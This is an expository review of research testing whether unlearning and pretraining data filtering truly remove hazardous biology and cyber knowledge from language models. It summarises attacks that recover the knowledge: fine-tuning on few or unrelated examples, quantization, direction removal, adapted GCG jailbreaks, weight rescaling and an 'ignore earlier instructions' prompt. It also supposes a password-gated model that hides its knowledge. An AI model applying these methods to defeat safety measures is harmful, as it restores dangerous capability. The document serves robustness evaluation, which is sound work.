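h is the model's representation of the text at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's representation. The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets its length. The first term replaces the representation of hazardous text with a long, meaningless vector that later layers can't easily process. The second term keeps the representation of harmless text close to the original model's. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues applied this at layer 7 and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

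Their scores before and after RMU were:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The MMLU averages conceal some damage, because scores on virology and computer security fell sharply.

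To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues also trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the correct answers from the model's representations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. They then ran GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG jailbroke the ordinary Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

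In one of their own experiments, however, an unlearned model's score recovered after they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set. They considered this outside their threat model, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before deploying a model. The experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge had been removed, because the model may have relearned it from the texts.

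### Retraining on other facts

A better test is to retrain the model on data that does not contain the test answers. Suppose unlearning seems to have removed a hundred dates from a model. If the model gets twenty of them right after retraining on only the other eighty, it must have retained those twenty, because the dates are unrelated and cannot be worked out from one another.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The collections covered MMLU questions, WMDP questions and the years of twentieth-century events. To stop one WMDP question from giving away the answer to another, they removed near-duplicates so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 questions remained.

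They tested RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better, while the other method trains it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on the material to be kept fell by no more than 5 per cent. They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's score after retraining) / (original model's score after the same retraining)

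For knowledge from the model's original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent.

This ratio does not subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scores 70 per cent after retraining and the unlearned one scores 62, the recovery rate is 89 per cent. But guessing gives 25 per cent on four-option questions, so the unlearned model has 37 of the original's 45 points above chance, or 82 per cent. A model that guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 36 per cent.

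If unlearning removes the facts, the retrained model should score no better than one that was never trained on them. Deeb and Roger could measure that level only for a fourth collection, of invented birthdays. A model that had not previously been trained on any of these birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on the test group after training on the others.

Deeb and Roger taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers seemed to work, with recovery rates below 35 per cent, but the rate remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from recent fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to remove. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model had recovered the birthdays, but the data listed some names twice with different dates. They found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.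 The corrected result suggests that testing unlearning on invented facts a model has just been taught may make it look more thorough than it would be on the model's older knowledge.

There was no such control for the real facts, since every version of Llama 3 had been trained on text about the twentieth century. Retraining on WMDP questions might also teach a model to recognize correct answers from their wording, a weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found in the biology questions. The original model got the same retraining, but any points that both models gain this way raise the ratio. This objection applies less to the questions about historical events, because their answer options are four different years, and recovery was just as high on those questions.

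Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some of them. The score on the concealed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on others brought it back to 83 per cent. In another experiment, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered most of the historical dates. So the need to keep the model useful was not the only thing preventing removal.

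### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, needed even less data. They attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, along with two versions they trained themselves. They trained one with NPO (negative preference optimization), a common unlearning method that makes the answers in the forget set less likely. For comparison, they trained the other with DPO, a standard way of training a model to refuse. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions.

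| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| An optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the scores of all three models. A retain set can include general biology, so Łucki and colleagues may overstate slightly when they call these examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, but ten of them could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. Qi and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they fine-tuned TAR on its own retain set.

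Removing a direction requires no training. The attacker measures how unlearning has shifted the model's representations on average, then cancels that shift while the model runs. The measurement requires the original model or a close substitute. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had already described a simpler version in July 2024, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Łucki and colleagues report that it reached 54.2 per cent. One average shift per layer can hold little of the information needed to answer 1,273 questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the unlearned model's weights.

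Łucki and colleagues' results also help explain why the original tests of RMU missed this. When they tried to read answers from the model's representations, they too found almost nothing, because RMU fills them with noise. The knowledge is still in the weights, and the model can use it once the noise is gone. The noise also disrupts the standard GCG search, much as gradient masking disrupts attacks on image classifiers. Łucki and colleagues therefore adapted GCG to look for text that keeps the model from recognising a hazardous topic, so that the noise never starts. Deeb and Roger point out that people had also got past RMU by hand, even though it resisted many automated attacks.

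A model that recovers its test score is not always a useful assistant. After the adapted GCG attack, the model could discuss WMDP questions again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

NPO held up best against most of these attacks, which Łucki and colleagues see as a sign of deeper unlearning. It also did more damage to the model, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent.

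### Loosely related text

An attacker may not have any of the data used for unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore used public articles on topics from 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from them. After checking that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question, they fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B on them. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10.

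In one case, the average mark was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which simply trains the model to predict the forget set worse, and 6.2 after relearning. When they used low-rank training for the unlearning on Zephyr-7B, the marks were:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

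The original model scored 5.92. Part of the rise may reflect better writing rather than recovered knowledge, because the unlearned models often produced broken text, and a judge could give a fluent but wrong answer a higher score. Relearning recovered the multiple-choice answers of the model unlearned with RMU, but Hu and colleagues could not get that model to complete sentences with the missing knowledge.

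A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how such recovery can work when unlearning makes two names less likely without breaking the link between them. They had Llama 2 7B memorise lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred several times, then made it unlearn the lists. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", without showing it "Mark" again. When the pair had originally occurred seven times, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of retraining. It did so in 23 per cent of tests when the pair had occurred three times, and never when it had occurred once.

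The choice of text also mattered. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20 per cent of tests, and gibberish did so in 9 per cent. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better with related text, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes more of the effect to sentence structure shared with the forget set than to a shared topic. If that is right, a test using harmless text on the same topic but with different sentence structures could underestimate how much knowledge the model retains.

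*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that fine-tuning tests a new model instead of the unlearned one. Its researchers changed only the prompt, emphasising words that unlearning had taught the model to overlook, and recovered about twice as much knowledge as sampling many responses did. The objection matters less for models with open weights, because attackers can fine-tune them anyway. The basic logic of the test also still holds, because the new model could not have learned the missing facts from fine-tuning data that did not contain them.

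### Recovery by rounding

Users of open-weight models often store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this alone can undo unlearning. Storing a weight w with N bits replaces it with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200, and unlearning changes another weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, Δ is 25 and both values become 25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56, and the values become 29.7 and 32.8. Researchers usually make small changes during unlearning to avoid damaging the model. In three common benchmarks, they used learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

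Zhang and colleagues tested six versions of gradient ascent and NPO on models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the versions included a constraint to keep the model useful. With these, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision, and 83 per cent at 4 bits. The scores below measure how closely a model reproduces passages from the novels:

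| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs kept close to the original | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, outputs kept close to the original | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The model in the last row is a control that was not fine-tuned on the novels. Quantization did not improve its score, so quantization must have uncovered knowledge in the other models rather than added any. On questions about the novels' content, the score of the model in the fourth row rose from 2.9 to 33.7, close to the original model's 36.8 at 4 bits, even though the fourth row looks much better than the two above it.

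Quantization restored none of the knowledge targeted by unconstrained gradient ascent, but only because that method had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep. The experiments tested knowledge that the models had learned by fine-tuning, none of it about weapons. They are still strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because the attacker supplies no training data.

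Zhang and colleagues also proposed a repair called SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With SURE, one version of gradient ascent scored 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. Another version's accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested SURE themselves and report that it is very sensitive to its settings.

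### Repairs since 2025

Unlearning can leave traces of a capability in a model's weights even when the model behaves as if it never had that capability. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) recounts that Lee and colleagues trained a capable model to behave like one that had never learned a certain capability, and it still recovered the capability faster than a model that had never had it.

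*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a way to discard the old weights. After ordinary unlearning, a developer trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted ability. The researchers removed Korean from one model, and multiplication and division from another. They compared how fast the distilled models and models retrained from scratch without those abilities relearned them, highlighting the run least favourable to the defense for each method. The distilled models relearned substantially more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. The method is promising because it addresses the cause of the problem, but it requires training a new model, and these results come from its own developers.

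Another approach trains the model against relearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that NPO leaves a model at a point where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning. The repair looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_forget is high when the model shows the unwanted knowledge, and L_retain is high when it loses useful abilities. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change δ to the weights, up to size ρ. As with TAR, the training covers only the attacks it simulates, so a change larger than ρ may still undo the unlearning.

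The developers of other repairs have tested them in quite different ways:

- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes breaking up the uniform sentence structure of the forget set. In its researchers' own experiments, this consistently reduced relearning from harmless text.
- The researchers behind *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), a method against toxic language, borrowed three of Łucki and colleagues' attacks, including fine-tuning on 10 forget-set or 1,000 retain-set examples. Using outsiders' attacks makes the test partly independent, but Łucki and colleagues had designed some of them with RMU in mind, so they may miss weaknesses specific to the new method.
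- *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate another model that has instructions to withhold certain knowledge. Its developers tested resistance to reverse engineering with a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. The score on the forgotten material rose only from 5.98 to 7.27, compared with a rise from 4.52 to 37.62 for the model with written instructions.

The DUET result provides little evidence about fine-tuning. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), a study of combining unlearned models, found relearning "substantially more aggressive" than attacks through prompts.

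An informal forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, reports outside tests of several unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, including ILU-RMU, a repaired form of RMU. An experiment targeting the model's refusal mechanism recovered no knowledge from the only version on which the author could run it properly. This is mildly encouraging, but the post also concludes that refusal and unlearning seem to be separate mechanisms in ILU-RMU, so an attack on one would not be expected to undo the other.

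*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) still treated Deeb and Roger's 88 per cent result as the problem to solve, and described the reason for this weakness as poorly understood.

### When nothing comes back

If a model gives correct answers that its retraining data could not have taught it, the knowledge was still in the weights. If it gives none, the knowledge may be gone, or the attack may have failed to recover it. Deeb and Roger give the example that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Their test also works only for separate facts. It cannot easily measure whether a skill such as programming is gone, because retraining on one part of a skill also improves the rest.

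Resistance to fine-tuning makes a negative result even harder to interpret. If a developer trained a model to show dangerous knowledge only after a secret password, and also made it resist fine-tuning, a tester without the password would recover nothing even though the model still had all the knowledge. For this reason, Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected by RepNoise with an unusually wide range of settings, and it then scored as well as the original model after fine-tuning.

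Measuring how many steps a model takes to relearn the material avoids some of these problems, but a recovery in 500 steps means little unless researchers know how many steps a similar model would need to learn the material for the first time. They can find out by training a model without the material, as the developers of filtered models have done. For existing models, Deeb and Roger ask developers to state whether a method is meant to remove knowledge or only make it harder to reach, and to release the code and the unlearned model so that others can attack it.

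## Tests of models trained on filtered data

Developers can avoid leftover knowledge by removing dangerous material from the data before they train the model. An attacker then has to teach the model the material instead of recovering it. The leading claim of tamper resistance for open-weight language models, made in *Deep Ignorance*, rests on this idea. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the paper in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

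### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and kept the 6,178 terms most specific to the hazardous topics. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training data. In a test that included ordinary web pages, this term filter caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. An optional second stage therefore uses a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones in the training data. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

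The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The "strong filter" removed every flagged document. The "weak filter" did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final phase, which kept more harmless scientific text. They also trained a model on unfiltered data as a control, which most unlearning experiments lack.

O'Brien and colleagues scored the 405 WMDP biology questions that models can guess from the answer options separately from the other 868:

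| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the test, so the filtered models' scores are weaker evidence of knowledge than they appear. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the low scores, because further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects raised the score on the 868 questions by only about 2 points, with or without the weak filter. On tests of general ability, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

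### Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for two passes through the whole forget set, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank fine-tuning. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work lasted 3,000 steps, and Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR lasted at most 1,000.

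O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times better than models protected by Circuit Breakers, the strongest earlier method in previous comparisons. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

The published curves average the four attacks, and averaging can hide the most successful one, as it did with TAR. Four runs are also few for a claim about the worst case, and O'Brien and colleagues write that other attacks would probably extract more from their models.

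They also accept that thousands of extra steps would be little burden to an attacker, and expect that getting good training data would be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Their expectation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because the attackers already had a suitable dataset.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

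A model can use dangerous information that it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstract in the prompt. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the information too.

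Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. In tests on smaller models that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text, filtering gave little protection against fine-tuning and made the models easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but not to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

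The main limitation is the size and quality of the models. They had no chat training and much less training data than competing models, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 72 per cent. A more capable model might learn the missing material faster, or infer it from the remaining data.

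OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It had reduced the biology text in the model's training data, so it expected the model to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that filtering. The biology scores were about what one would expect without filtering. OpenAI concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", although it added that attackers might not gain much from training the model on more biology either. As O'Brien and colleagues note, the large developers that mention filtering do not say precisely what they removed or how they checked the result, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or OpenAI's filter was too weak.

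In *Deep Ignorance*, the same team built the filter, trained the models and attacked them. But it published the models and code, and withheld only its dataset of filtered training text as a precaution. The WMDP questions are public, and researchers can apply for the forget set, so outsiders can repeat the attack or try a better one.

### Rescaling the weights

Domenic Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested models trained on filtered data in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise. Their attack relies on the fact that two sets of weights can produce exactly the same responses but react differently to fine-tuning.

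A language model decides how much one word should draw on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, which it computes with separate weights. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, the changes cancel:

(8q) · (k/8) = q · k

The model behaves as before, but further training affects it differently. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs ab. An attacker trains it to output 2 by minimising ½(ab − 2)² with a learning rate of 0.01. The output starts at 1 both when a = b = 1 and when a = 8 and b = 1/8, but one training step raises it to 1.02 in the first case and 1.64 in the second.

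With plain gradient descent, multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α has the same effect as dividing the query weights' learning rate by α² and multiplying the key weights' learning rate by α². This can speed up an attack or slow it down, depending on the model.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the strong-filter model, each with its original weights and with rescaled ones. They trained on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps and tested the models on 100 others. Each row below is the average of three runs that differed only in the order of the training questions.

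| Model | Rescaling (α) | Score on training questions | Score on 100 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With rescaling, the same attack recovered 8.7 points more from the filtered model and 17.3 points less from the unfiltered one. Although the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material, its rescaled version scored lower than the original filtered model.

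These figures are imprecise because each run was scored on only 100 questions. If the runs are treated as independent, the spread between them implies a standard error of about 4.6 points for the 8.7-point gain and 4.1 points for the 17.3-point loss, so the loss is much more certain than the gain. All 12 runs used the same questions, so the spread doesn't show how much different questions would have changed the scores.

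In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their experiment does not support a claim that strong. They trained for 293 steps on the benchmark's own questions, whereas the original attack trained for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. They also kept the 405 guessable questions, so some of the gain may come from learning how correct answers are usually worded. The rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. Later in the paper, they limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget", which is fairer.

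The experiment refutes one way of measuring tamper resistance, but it doesn't refute the claim in *Deep Ignorance*. A fixed attack can work more slowly on one model than on another even if both contain the same knowledge. A developer could make an unfiltered model look resistant by rescaling its weights before the test, and an attacker could reverse the change in a single pass over them. Testers should therefore try several rescalings or tune the learning rate separately for different parts of the model. A direct test of the claim in *Deep Ignorance* would repeat the 10,000-step attack on rescaled models and score them on the 868 harder questions.

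The paper's main argument is mathematical. Deeb and Roger had defined removal of a fact as zero mutual information between the fact and the model's weights. Rosati and colleagues show that zero mutual information, whether with the removed data or with the correct answers, doesn't guarantee slow relearning. In their example, the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is ax. At release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is

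½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. With a learning rate of 1, a single step moves a to 1, and the model is always right. The model contained no information about the answer, but it was already built in a way that made the answer easy to learn.

A single counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that filtered language models are like this toy model. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow attacks. They argue that a guarantee must also limit how the model can change during fine-tuning. Rosati has worked on defenses of that kind, so the conclusion supports his own line of research, but anyone can check the proof.

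### Evo 2 and other biological models

Some of the most discouraging results for filtering come from models trained on biological sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing ability in the 7-billion-parameter version. None of them had built Evo 2, and several had worked on WMDP or on the repeat tests of TAR.

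Fine-tuning worked better when the test viruses were more closely related to those in the fine-tuning data. For a new species from the same genus, the model needed at most 50 steps, or less than an hour on one graphics processor, to predict the sequences about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Fine-tuning helped much less with a new genus. It reduced the model's average perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence, by about 20 per cent in one virus family and made no significant difference in another.

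Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 ranks the effects of mutations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory measurements, fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still low but close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Evo 2's developers had treated the original low score as evidence that the model knew little about these viruses. An attacker can evidently undo much of the filtering's effect with few resources, but the recovered ability is modest.

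Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so nobody knows how much the filter weakened it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models with and without viral proteins. They used the design of ESM-2, a common protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

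Filtering worked well before the models were attacked. It made them worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The most expensive recovery, on the largest model, cost $47 to $79 in computing time. It used less than half a per cent of the computation needed to train the model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

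This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less directly than it may seem to, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attack at 305 million tokens. By the same estimate, the longest recovery took between 0.8 and 1.3 billion, so a longer attack might have broken their models too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50, and they treat this as the cost of reversing the safeguard. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models resisted the attack.

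The larger difference is that the data for attacking a language model may be much harder to get than protein sequences. Most of the sequences an attacker would need are already public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left out the cost of finding them. Their results offer some support for controlling data as well, because the models did not readily learn about one virus family from data on the others.

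Outsiders can't easily check this refutation. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the weights, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code because they considered their conclusion potentially dangerous. They published the settings, and the underlying sequences are public, so another group could train the models again. At the prices they used, training each of the largest models would cost roughly $19,000, and the group would need one with filtering and one without. A repeat would be useful because they trained each model only once.

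There is some reason to trust the result anyway. Several members of the team work at the AI Security Institute, which also helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so they had no obvious interest in making filtering look bad. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a study by Black and colleagues in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

### Filtering single tokens

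Removing whole documents wastes useful text and can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In the more effective version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them.

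The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

The advantage was much smaller under attack. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Models trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as models treated with RMU, and models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. A large effect before fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably predict how much fine-tuning the effect will withstand.

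They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models on their main test, so it is unclear whether filtering will protect much larger models better or worse.

### DETER

Another method combines filtering with active suppression. To test it, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the removed text. In its simplest form, this step is

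θ ← θ + cη ∇L(θ)

where L is the loss on the removed text, η the current learning rate and c the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the loss rise instead of fall. Gradient ascent after training often damages the model, but here the ordinary steps in between help preserve its other abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted the tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. For each model, they chose the learning rate and schedule that worked best for the attacker. The numbers are millions of tokens:

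| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering. But 2.09 million tokens is 0.01 per cent of the model's training data, and less than 1 per cent of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Every model reached the unfiltered model's loss within the budget. On medical exam questions, DETER also no longer outperformed token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

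The table includes a second test of token filtering, by Glarou and Jaggi, who did not invent it. Token filtering again did better than document filtering, but by a factor of about 2 at the largest model size, compared with almost 9 in Rathi and Radford's own experiments. The two studies used different model sizes and removed different amounts of text, so the figures are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi were also testing a rival to their own method, though they published their code.

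Glarou and Jaggi's claim for DETER also rests on their own tests, which used one training run per model and three fine-tuning runs for each figure in the table. They changed the strength of the suppression for the largest model, which makes the trend across sizes harder to judge. They do not claim that the trend will continue in larger models or with dangerous knowledge.

A side experiment in DETER shows that poor performance before an attack doesn't guarantee resistance to it. In an earlier version, the suppression steps and the ordinary steps shared the running averages that the training program uses to set the size and direction of each update. The models looked far worse at medicine before the attack, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping the averages separate fixed this. Since DETER's main result is a count of fine-tuning tokens,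 the rescaling that changed the results for *Deep Ignorance* would be an obvious attack for outsiders to try.

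## Standard test suites run on many defenses

Most of the outside tests so far covered a few defenses that the attackers had picked, and each defense faced different attacks. With a standard test suite, researchers run the same attacks on every defense, so the results can be compared. Readers can also calculate the share of defenses that failed, as long as the researchers report the ones that held too.

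### AutoAttack

The best-known suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so a defense cannot stop it by masking gradients.

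One of the PGD versions also uses a new loss. In its basic form, this is

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 6 and the other two score 0 and −2, the loss is −6/8 = −0.75. Defensive distillation at T = 20 might turn these scores into 120, 0 and −40, but the loss would still be −0.75. Inflating the scores, which made distillation look robust, therefore doesn't hide the gradient of this loss.

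An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Results can differ greatly between attacks. On one CIFAR-10 model, whose developers had reported 31 per cent robust accuracy, PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 89 per cent, while PGD with the new loss reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from papers at leading conferences, not counting defenses that use randomness:

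| Accuracy compared with the original paper | Models |
|---|---|
| More than 30 points lower | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points lower | 5 |
| Up to 10 points lower | 35 |
| Not lower | 1 |

For the one exception, the developers had run PGD from 180 different starting points per image, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of theirs. Croce and Hein also tested randomized defenses, and all nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

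Almost every paper had overstated its model's robustness, but more than half of the 49 figures changed by less than 5 percentage points. The measured robustness of Mądry's adversarially trained model, for example, fell from 47 to 44 per cent. The smallest differences may be noise, because some of the original figures came from only part of the test set. On average, AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests, so the larger drops reflect better attacks more than extra computation.

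By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack, since another attack may work better.

### Eleven attacks on unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on 65 language models that had unlearned dangerous biology (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). They made 64 of the models by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saving eight versions from each method as training progressed. The other was a TAR model that its makers had released.

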